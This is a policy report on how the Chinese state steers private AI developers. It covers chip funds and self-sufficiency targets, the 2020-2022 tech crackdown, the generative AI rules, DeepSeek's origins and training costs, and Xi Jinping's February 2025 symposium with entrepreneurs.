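# How the Chinese State Treats Its Leading AI Developers: Industrial Policy, Self-Sufficiency and Leaders' Meetings with Entrepreneurs

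## How the Chinese state directs private AI companies

China's best-known AI models come from private companies, including the e-commerce group Alibaba, the start-up Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which a hedge-fund manager founded. People around the world download and use their models. Although no ministry designed these models, officials and state media treat the companies as national assets. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, described it as one member of the "China team". *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of field notes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, reports that the state now owns part of DeepSeek and that the company's valuation rests partly on an expectation that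 the state will underwrite its success.

The Communist Party wants self-reliance, its term for controlling the technologies it considers vital, and it cannot achieve this with state companies alone. Party leaders prefer an economy centred on the state, the analyst Alfredo Montufar-Helu told the Taipei Times (2025), but they recognise that private firms can help China overcome foreign technology restrictions through innovation. So the Party wants these companies to succeed and also wants to steer them. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which leaders loosen control when they think China is behind in technology or the economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 disrupted this pattern because confidence in Chinese AI rose while the economy stayed sluggish. The paper concludes that Beijing's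 next moves have become harder to predict.

### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time of its release. Developers train it by having computers process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Inference means running the finished model for users. A single answer takes very little processing compared with a training run, but a popular service has to produce answers all day.

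Both jobs need compute, or processing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China through export controls, which require government permission to send listed goods or technology abroad.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that anyone may download, run and modify the model, even if the training data and methods stay secret. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and customers use it through an app or a paid connection. The difference matters to a government that wants control because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

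### Who decides what

Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that real political power lies with the Party rather than the government, and that the Party exercises it either through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state bodies. At the top is the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, which generally meets once a month, according to Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026). Its most powerful members form the Standing Committee, headed by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president. The State Council, the government's cabinet, issues the large development plans, while the ministries and agencies below it issue almost all the binding rules on AI.

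| Body | Main powers over AI companies |
|---|---|
| State planner (National Development and Reform Commission) | Drafts economic plans, reviews investments, helps build out national compute, coordinates AI policy across ministries |
| Internet regulator (Cyberspace Administration of China) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules, runs the registration and testing of models before release |
| Industry ministry | Promotes industrial uses, co-signs AI rules, oversees institutes that set standards and test products |
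| Science ministry | Funds major national projects, advises leaders on long-term strategy |
| Commerce ministry | Runs China's own export controls |
| Local governments | Give subsidies, office space, some compute and introductions to leaders |

Some of these roles are official and some are inferred. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, China's leaders apparently asked the state planner to coordinate AI policy, but they never announced the decision. Sheehan's evidence includes conversations in China and the order of signatures on major regulations, in which the planner has been second since mid-2023. Sheehan warns that parts of this account are informed speculation.

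The internet regulator serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. For years the regulator's staff tested models mainly for political content. Sheehan finds that in roughly the past two years they have also begun to address AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of human control.

Less is publicly known about the Central Science and Technology Commission. The Party created it in 2023 and put Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and Standing Committee member, in charge. According to Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, Ding trained as an engineer and worked for nearly two decades in materials research and science administration. The science ministry houses the commission's office. Goodrich used scattered notices by ministries and cities to work out that the commission approves laboratories,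 national megaprojects and regional innovation zones, reviews research spending and seems to meet every quarter. Goodrich found almost no public references linking it to semiconductors or AI, and could only presume that it was working on both in private.

Ding has stayed in the role. In January 2026, Ding called for greater self-reliance and a stronger leading role for enterprises in innovation, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). In October, Ding discussed AI with foreign executives and scholars, including Tim Cook, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

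### What local officials gain from backing AI

Much of the money and help that start-ups receive comes from cities and provinces. Graylin, who attended WAIC, heard that access to local leaders is often the most valuable part of this support, and that superiors judge regional leaders on four measures: job creation, growth in business and the tax base, innovation output, and social stability.

*Climate goals for officials + Textile sector + Alcohol industry*, a briefing from the German research institute MERICS, gives a longer and sometimes contradictory list that adds public services, the environment and political loyalty. It also cites a 2025 meta-analysis of more than 60 studies on what gets officials promoted. Economic performance had the strongest correlation with promotion, followed by environmental performance, while social stability had a negligible effect. The last result may only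 mean that officials aren't rewarded for maintaining stability, even though unrest can still end their careers.

An AI project suits these incentives well because an official can count it as growth, innovation and loyalty to a national priority all at once. The result is often waste. Some officials show their support for Beijing's priorities by "blindly pursuing" AI or electric vehicles without regard to local conditions, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why is the Communist Party of China warning cadres about their performance?* (2026). Xi has made the same complaint about localities that rushed into chips, and warned that officials who "launch projects indiscriminately" will be held accountable, as Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reported in March. The Party began a five-month campaign that spring to change how officials think about achievement. Beijing has signalled that promotion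 will depend less on headline growth, but it has kept its growth targets, according to the Asia Society's *China 5* (2026). Officials have seen growth decide careers for decades, so they have some reason to wait and see whether promotion criteria really change.

### From plans to prosecution

Plans are the state's softest instrument. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) published its opinions on "AI+", a programme to spread AI through the economy, with a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Companies can legally ignore such a target, but officials and investors learn from a plan where support will go. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* argues that private firms must align with state priorities to secure that support.

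The state backs its plan with funds and subsidies. The central government has invested in chips through the "Big Fund" since 2014 and set up a National AI Fund in 2025. Local governments run many more funds. Singer and Sheehan cite an average of 238 new government venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, often in inland regions where private investors were scarce. Such funding can make the state a shareholder. Graylin reports that central and local bodies both want equity in start-ups, and that founders with plans abroad often resist because a state owner can become a liability in foreign markets.

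The state influences AI companies by buying their products. Police and city governments bought facial recognition on a large scale in the late 2010s, which gave companies such as SenseTime revenue and shaped what they built. The AI+ opinions call for greater use of government purchasing to support AI.

Officials can also give a company instructions without publishing a rule, a practice called informal guidance or window guidance. Without a published rule, companies have nothing to appeal against, and what outsiders know about the guidance comes mostly from leaks to journalists.

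Licensing is legally binding: a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to register its model with the internet regulator, whose requirements include testing. Companies have some say in the rules. In April 2023, the regulator proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs. Scholars objected publicly, and Baidu and other companies lobbied in private. Singer and Sheehan found that the softer version the regulator issued that July included many of the scholars' and companies' suggestions.

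Besides licensing companies, the state can penalize them. During the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, regulators halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. State entities also took seats on some company boards. These measures were severe but administrative. The harshest tool is criminal prosecution, which threatens a founder's liberty as well as the business, but none of these three cases relied on it.

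### How a phrase becomes a subsidy

The AI+ opinions call for a supply of compute that is "accessible to all, easy to use, cost-effective, environmentally friendly, and secure". They put the state planner in charge of coordination and require every region to adapt the policy to local conditions. They contain no subsidy rate or budget.

The province of a hypothetical mid-sized inland city repeats the phrase in its own plan. The city's Party secretary, who wants to report some innovation, asks the science bureau for a scheme, and the bureau offers vouchers worth 40 per cent of the cost of renting AI chips. A local start-up rents 2 million yuan of computing time, paying 1.2 million in cash and the rest with a voucher, which the data centre redeems at the bureau for 800,000 yuan. At the end of the year, the city reports to the province how many companies it helped and how many models they trained.

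Shenzhen's "training vouchers" cover up to 50 per cent of a company's computing bill, or 60 per cent for start-ups, with a ceiling of 10 million yuan per company, according to the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026). The bureau pays the compute provider after the work is done, and the provider and customer may not have ownership ties, which stops a group from billing itself. At the 50 per cent rate, a company gains nothing more once its bill passes 20 million yuan, so the scheme matters more to small developers than to the makers of frontier models. Shenzhen has set aside 500 million yuan for the vouchers, according to Xinhua's *How China's Shenzhen is transforming into an AI-powered city* (2026). Shanghai offered 600 million yuan in subsidies for up to 30 per cent of the cost of renting computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal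 Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025).

Subsidies can also enforce registration requirements. Shenzhen gives separate "model vouchers" to businesses that buy AI services. Under the rules of the Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, the vouchers cover only models registered with the national internet regulator, so a developer that doesn't register loses subsidised customers.

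Shanghai announced its vouchers in July 2025, a month before the State Council published the AI+ opinions, so policy did not simply pass from the centre to the cities. Shenzhen's scheme covers computing services completed as early as July 2024, and its guide does not list the AI+ opinions among the four policy documents it is based on. One of the four does have "new quality productive forces" in its title, a slogan of Xi's from 2023 that the State Council also used. Cities often act on a leader's general phrase before any detailed plan exists, and Beijing then spreads what seems to work. The AI+ opinions direct officials to summarise best practices and adopt them more widely.

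### Meetings, and how analysts read them

Because so much guidance is unwritten, companies and foreign analysts study leaders' public appearances. Four kinds of event matter most here.

At a symposium (*zuotanhui*), leaders listen to selected speakers and then state the official line. The official summary, or readout, is often the only public record, and it can contain very little detail. When Xi met private entrepreneurs on 17 February 2025, the first readout, Xinhua's *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025), was three sentences long. It named the leaders present but did not report what anyone said.

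Politburo study sessions are closed lectures that the Politburo has held regularly since 2002 (Gore 2020, *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*). The general secretary picks the topic, invited experts speak and often make policy recommendations, and the general secretary usually closes with a speech. The Center for Strategic Translation stresses that the choice of topic also signals priorities to officials across the country. At a session on AI, Xi praised the country's progress but acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, according to the readout in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*.

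On an inspection tour, a leader visits a place or a company and gives instructions there. The Botswana Daily News (2026) reported that Xi did this in 2026 in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, where he urged local officials to carry out policy and deliver results. A public conference such as WAIC has a much wider audience, including foreign governments, and outsiders can study the leader's whole speech.

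Analysts look at who was invited to symposiums, who spoke and where people sat. After the February 2025 symposium, Chinese commentators drew up seating charts from photographs and video to work out which companies were in favour, according to Fortune (2025). The Jamestown Foundation has compared the topics of study sessions over several years to see which technologies leaders care about.

Analysts read new phrases most closely. In his WAIC speech of July 2026, Xi spoke of "loss of control" over AI. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, called this Xi's first known use of the phrase about AI specifically, but was not sure that Chinese leaders meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. Kendra Schaefer took the speech as a sign of tighter regulation and more testing before release. Xiaomeng Lu saw a real shift in posture but left open whether it was strategic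 or opportunistic. All three were reading the same public text, whereas analysts have only a summary of a study session.

The state's signals sometimes conflict. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering limits on the export of advanced models, while heads of Chinese AI labs told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing weights. Graylin suggests that the labs may not yet have heard about the limits, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that the planned limits may have been narrower than a general ban on open weights.

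Observers can read a leader's intentions correctly and still be misled if no action follows. A week after the February 2025 symposium, the economist Michael Pettis (2025) argued that such meetings were unlikely to produce much beyond "a surge in hopeful articles" unless Beijing also spent more to support demand. He was judging the meeting by the budget, which takes longer to assess than a guest list but is much harder to arrange for show.

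## 2014 to January 2025: chip targets, the technology crackdown and the rise of DeepSeek

China's leaders put large sums into chips three years before they had a national plan for AI. In 2014 the central government set up the Big Fund, formally the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, to buy stakes in chip companies. It raised 138.7 billion yuan that year, 204.1 billion in a second phase in 2019 and 344 billion in a third in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The three phases total almost 687 billion yuan, or about $96 billion.

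METI, Japan's economy ministry, put the budgets of local government chip funds at about 333 billion yuan in 2017, more than twice the Big Fund's first phase. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, estimated that China's total state-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion by 2024, roughly three times what the US set aside for chip production under the CHIPS Act. Chinese government funds often take a board seat as well as shares, and can influence a company's decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026).

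### Chip targets and results

In May 2015 the State Council published Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to upgrade ten sectors, from chips to farm machinery. The plan described Chinese manufacturing as "large but not strong" and highly dependent on other countries for core technology, according to *Notice of the State Council on the Publication of Made in China*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

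Blaugher and colleagues point out that the 70 per cent target in Made in China 2025 covers "core basic components and key basic materials" across the whole economy. Rhodium Group's *Was MIC25 Successful* (2025) found no explicit self-sufficiency target for chips in the plan. Journalists often report, however, that Beijing wanted China to make 70 per cent of its own chips by 2025. Ye's *China to fall short of Made in China 2025 localisation target* attributes that goal to Made in China 2025, while The Korea Times (2026) attributes it to the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025.

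An advisory committee led by a vice premier published a technical roadmap that autumn, which CSET translated as *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020). The committee forecast that Chinese output would meet 49 per cent of domestic demand in 2020 and 75 per cent in 2030. Most analysts treat these forecasts as goals.

Estimates of China's progress vary widely. Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and deputy head of the national chip industry association, put the domestic share at 41.4 per cent in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable*. Goldman Sachs put it at about 14 per cent in 2024. For 2025, TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* forecast $33.6 billion of production in a market worth $183 billion, or about 18 per cent.

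| Year | What the figure counts | Share of Chinese chip demand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Local output, as the roadmap's committee estimated it | 41% | CSET |
| 2019 | All chips made in China | 15.7% | Ye |
| 2019 | Chips from companies with headquarters in China | 6.1% | Ye |
| 2020 | Self-sufficiency (the roadmap forecast 49%) | 16.6% | Blaugher and colleagues |
| 2022 | Domestically produced chips by value, on Wei's measure | 41.4% | Tom's Hardware |
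| 2024 | Sales by domestic suppliers, by value | about 14% | The Korea Times |
| 2025 | All chips made in China (forecast) | about 18% | TechInsights |

Ownership explains part of the spread. Foreign companies' plants made more than half of the chips produced in China in 2019. These plants bring jobs and exports, but they would be little help if a foreign government ordered their owners to stop supplying Chinese customers. The roadmap's committee had also started from a generous estimate. Dan Kim and John VerWey, analysts cited by Blaugher and colleagues, wrote that the committee's picture of the industry in 2015 was "not necessarily a reflection of reality".

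The domestic share of the Chinese chip market understates the growth in production. The figures for 2019 and 2025 imply that the value of chips made in China rose by about 70 per cent, from $19.6 billion to $33.6 billion. But the market also grew by nearly half, so the domestic share rose by less than three percentage points.

Chinese companies did best in older kinds of chip, which go into cars and household appliances. Their share of the world's capacity to make older logic chips rose from 19 per cent in 2015 to 33 per cent in 2023. They met none of China's demand for memory chips in 2015 but between 10 and 15 per cent of it by 2022, according to Rhodium Group. They were weakest in the advanced processors used to train AI models. SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), has made chips at the 7-nanometre level with older equipment, though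 much less efficiently. Making much more advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

The effort to make more chips at home also increased China's need for foreign chipmaking equipment, and imports of it more than tripled between 2015 and 2023. Chinese toolmakers held 16 per cent of their home market in late 2024, while the roadmap goal had been 50 per cent by 2020. A few foreign governments could therefore slow the whole programme by restricting a small number of suppliers.

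### The 2017 plan for AI

In July 2017 the State Council published a development plan for AI. It called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its targets for the size of the core AI industry in those years were 150 billion, 400 billion and 1 trillion yuan. The plan admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

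Beijing relied on private companies to carry out much of this plan. That November the science ministry named four of them to a "national team": Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. Each was to build a platform that other companies could use.

These companies could still buy processors from Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, so they had little commercial reason to choose weaker products from companies that the Big Fund supported. As a result, China's chip and AI programmes were largely separate for a few years.

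### How chips became a matter of security

On 15 April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment. ZTE had broken US sanctions by supplying Iran and North Korea, and had promised to discipline the employees responsible. It paid them bonuses instead and misled the US government about it, according to the department's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018).

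The ban covered even off-the-shelf parts and threatened to put ZTE out of business, as the law firm Wiley explained in *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). Within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations. The department lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior leadership, and agreed to ten years of oversight by compliance monitors selected by the United States.

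Washington had a strong legal case, but Chinese leaders could also see that the United States was able to shut down a large Chinese company by withholding parts. Days after the ban, Xi gave a speech focused on "core technologies", according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center*. On 28 May, he told a conference of the country's top scientists and engineers that China could not expect to acquire such technology "through request, purchase, or begging", as translated in CCAS's *China-Leadership; Xi Jinping on Science and Technology*.

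The Party's theory journal published the speech three years later, and it is available in English as *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi, 2021). Xi named high-end chips and basic software among the bottlenecks. He argued that China could guarantee its economic and defence security only by holding core technologies in its own hands.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. Huawei designed many of its own chips, but the Taiwanese foundry TSMC manufactured the best of them. In 2020 the US government extended the restrictions to foreign factories that used American tools. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, and Huawei's smartphone business shrank rapidly.

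In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It later coordinated with Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea to limit their equipment exports as well. The controls applied to the whole country, so a Chinese AI developer could not regain access to Nvidia's best chips through a settlement like ZTE's, which had required a penalty and a new board.

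The first version of these rules covered only chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed down the links and sold Chinese customers modified versions called the A800 and H800. Washington closed this gap a year later. By mid-2024 Chinese companies were using up their stockpiled chips and rationing their AI services, according to *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024). The video platform Kuaishou limited the number of people who could test its video model. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance asked heavy business users to wait in line.

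National security was an aim of chip policy before 2018, since the 2015 roadmap listed it among the main reasons to build a chip industry. But self-sufficiency was not a primary goal of the original Made in China 2025 plan, according to The Wire China. Mischer (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, argues that the plan was at first meant mainly to keep growth from stalling before China became rich, and dates the broader drive for self-reliance to the US restrictions on ZTE and Huawei.

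The restrictions probably changed companies' interests more than planners' beliefs. In 2017, companies lost money if they chose a slower Chinese chip over a foreign one. After Washington cut off Huawei, using the slower chip protected them against losing their foreign supply, so they had their own reasons to want the industry that the state was subsidising.

### Corruption cases and a larger fund

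In July 2022 the Party's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and Lu Jun, the former head of the company that managed its investments. Several of their colleagues also came under investigation. That summer investigators detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, whose chip subsidiaries had received money from the fund. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other crimes.

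The fund was vulnerable to corruption because a small group of managers decided which companies would get billions of yuan, and few outsiders could judge whether a project made technical sense. Local governments also had failures. In Wuhan, a company called HSMC promised a chip plant worth 128 billion yuan, and in 2020 the district government had to take over the unfinished project.

Less than two years after the arrests, the central government created the Big Fund's third phase, which was slightly larger than the first two together. Che, of the South China Morning Post, reported that the finance ministry took the largest stake, 17 per cent, among 19 investors. Fortune suggested that recent successes by Chinese chipmakers and the widening American controls had encouraged Beijing to spend more. Missed targets and corrupt managers were weaker reasons to cut the budget once China could no longer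 count on buying what it failed to make. A month later, in *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference* (Xi, 2024), Xi told scientists that China must "firmly grasp the lifeline" of science and technology.

### The technology crackdown, 2020 to 2022

China's consumer internet companies had a much harder time in these years. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and of its affiliate Ant Group, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. Ant was about to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong and raise more than $34 billion, which would have been a world record. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

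Regulators had good reason to be concerned. Ant arranged a very large volume of consumer loans but kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books, leaving banks and other investors with nearly all the risk. But the regulators already knew this when they cleared the listing in October, and the most visible change since then was Ma's speech.

The other two big cases were also mixed. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4 per cent of its domestic sales in 2019, for pressing merchants to sell only on its platforms, a practice rivals had complained about for years. Didi sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021, and two days later the internet regulator opened a cybersecurity review. It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange within a year and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan.

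Entrepreneurs learned that officials could tolerate a business practice for years and then punish it within weeks. They also had reason to avoid public criticism and to check with every relevant agency before listing abroad. Xi had promised private entrepreneurs the Party's support at symposiums in 2018 and July 2020, but his promises had offered little protection. Ant's listing collapsed less than four months after the second symposium. Colin Huang of the shopping platform Pinduoduo and Zhang Yiming of ByteDance, both around 40, gave up their top posts in 2021. Neither blamed politics, but many observers suspected they wanted to be less conspicuous.

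The crackdown hit some private companies harder than others. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry, while makers of chips, batteries and industrial equipment continued to receive subsidies. Investors concluded that money was safer in the technologies Beijing wanted. AI was a national priority, but much of the talent, data and computing power belonged to the same internet companies that regulators had been disciplining. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Beijing needed those companies to respond.

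### Softer rules for generative AI

The internet regulator's first reaction to ChatGPT was still strict. After scholars and companies objected to its draft rules of April 2023, as Singer and Sheehan describe, the regulator rewrote the provisions that developers found hardest to meet. The final version took effect that August.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
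| Research | Rules covered development as well as use | Exemption for developers who do not offer a service to the Chinese public |
| Training data | Developers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Developers must take effective measures to improve it |
| Outputs | Must be true and accurate | Developers must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden outputs | Developers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Developers must remove the content and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
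| Penalties | Specific fines of up to 100,000 yuan | Penalties under existing laws |

The changes to the rules on data and outputs mattered most. Language models compose text from statistical patterns and sometimes produce false statements, so developers could not have guaranteed accuracy, but they can show that they have taken measures to improve it. The regulator kept the registration requirement and the rule that outputs uphold "core socialist values".

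Lobbying alone may not explain the change. In 2023 China was behind in the technology and its economy was weak, and Singer and Sheehan found that leaders usually loosen control under those conditions. At the end of August, Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the general public.

### DeepSeek's origins

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades shares with computer models. Liang Wenfeng, who studied engineering at Zhejiang University, co-founded the fund in 2015. It used machine learning to predict prices and bought more and more chips to do so. By 2021 it was building a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s at a cost of around 1 billion yuan. The United States banned sales of that chip to China in 2022. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's money and access to its computers.

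DeepSeek has never published a full count of its chips. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a modified Nvidia chip that was legal to export to China until October 2023. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, including models that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. That estimate is uncertain, but DeepSeek clearly had more chips than the 2,048 it used to train V3.

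High-Flyer's profits paid for DeepSeek's research, and DeepSeek took no money from outside investors before 2025. Liang told Chinese interviewers that venture capitalists wanted products and a quick return, while he wanted to do research. He said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the embargo on advanced chips was. Because High-Flyer funded it, DeepSeek could publish its models without worrying much about revenue, and no state fund had a seat on its board.

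### What the V3 training run cost

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The company reported that V3 performed about as well as leading closed models and cost $5.576 million to train. Newspapers often compared that figure with the more than $100 million that Sam Altman said OpenAI had spent on GPT-4.

DeepSeek (2024) set out the calculation in the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report. It counts GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. Pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), took 2.664 million GPU hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training, which shapes how the model answers, took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed a rental price of $2 per hour:

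2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000 = 2,788,000 GPU hours

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

On 2,048 chips, that many hours would take about 57 days.

The number of hours is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, in V3's case 37 billion. Engineers commonly estimate that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for V3. To finish pre-training in the reported time, each chip would have had to perform about 340 trillion calculations per second. That is roughly a third of the H800's maximum speed at ordinary 16-bit precision, and a smaller fraction of its maximum at the 8-bit precision that DeepSeek used for much of the work. If all 671 billion parameters had been active, the run would have needed about 18 times as much computing.

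*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method. Its formulas predict about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the number DeepSeek reported, and it concludes that V3 follows the known relationship between a model's size, its data and its training cost. The paper's cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing.

DeepSeek states that the dollar figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of serving users. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so the $2 rental price is an accounting assumption. At a hypothetical $30,000 per chip, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $61 million, 11 times the headline figure.

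During post-training, DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by distillation, which meant training it on outputs from a model in its R1 series. The 5,000 hours counted for post-training can hardly include the development of that other model. The $5.576 million is best read as the estimated cost for a team that already knew what to do to repeat the final training run once. It excludes what DeepSeek had spent to reach that point.

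On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained it from V3's base model using reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests in these subjects, and DeepSeek published its weights under a licence that allows almost any use. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips.

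### Distance from the state, or help from it

Many commentators credited DeepSeek's success to its distance from the state. Liang could spend High-Flyer's money on research without first persuading an official or an investor. The science ministry had not chosen DeepSeek for its national team, and no published plan had singled the company out. After a decade of the Big Fund, DeepSeek still trained V3 on chips that an American company, Nvidia, had designed and a Taiwanese one had made. Much of its engineering compensated for the slow links between these H800 chips, which Nvidia had limited to satisfy American export rules.

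Others pointed to what the state had provided. Nearly all of China's leading universities are public, and DeepSeek recruited heavily from them. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China. State companies also run the power grid and the telecommunications networks that DeepSeek's data centres depend on.

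The 2017 AI plan deserves only a little of this credit. The education ministry approved the first 35 undergraduate degrees in AI in 2019, and their first students graduated in 2023, the year Liang founded DeepSeek. So most of the company's researchers must have trained in older programmes in computer science, mathematics and engineering, which the state had been funding for decades.

Public universities and infrastructure, which were available to every Chinese AI company, help to explain why China had several laboratories close to the frontier in 2025, but not why DeepSeek stood out. Its independent funding and early purchase of chips better explain that. The purchase was partly lucky, since High-Flyer could not have known in 2021 that the A100 would soon be unavailable. Distance from the state was not essential to success, however. Alibaba, which had belonged to the national team and had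 paid a record fine, also produced some of the world's best open-weight models.

DeepSeek was always within the state's reach. Its chatbot followed Chinese content rules and refused to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The state did not yet own any of the company when it released R1, but on that day Liang attended a meeting in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on the government's annual report.

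## February 2025: Xi Jinping's symposium with private entrepreneurs

The meeting Liang Wenfeng attended on 20 January 2025 was routine. Before the legislature convenes each March, the premier asks people from different fields to comment on the draft government work report, which sets the year's economic goals. Liang was one of nine guests. The others included an economics dean, a bank executive, a deputy hospital director, an expert on ancient books, an Olympic gymnast and two specialists in robotics, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism*. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report, described how young Liang looked among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state conglomerates.

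DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so officials must have chosen Liang before they knew how the world would receive it. They more likely chose him because of V3, which had come out in December. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had attended the equivalent meeting in January 2024. Officials seem to have reserved a seat for AI and given it to a developer that stood out that year.

The Hangzhou city government noted in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025) that state television showed Liang speaking. The official readout did not record what he said. ChinaTalk saw the invitation as political recognition and expected it to both help and hurt DeepSeek. Recognition could attract private and state investment and government contracts, although Liang's past interviews suggested he was not seeking these. It could also lead to closer scrutiny and a "golden share", a small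 state holding that carries special rights over company decisions.

### Who attended on 17 February

Four weeks later Liang sat in the front row at a far more important meeting in Beijing. Xi Jinping gave the main speech, and Wang Huning, who heads the country's top political advisory body, presided. Li Qiang and Ding Xuexiang also attended, so four of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee were in the room.

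Six entrepreneurs spoke before Xi did: Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD, Liu Yonghao of the farming group New Hope, Yu Renrong of the chip designer Will Semiconductor, Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree, and Lei Jun of Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars. None ran a company whose main business was AI models. Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* identified others in the front row from television footage, including Liang, Jack Ma, Pony Ma of Tencent, Zeng Yuqun of the battery maker CATL, Leng Youbin of the dairy company Feihe and Qi Xiangdong of the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin.

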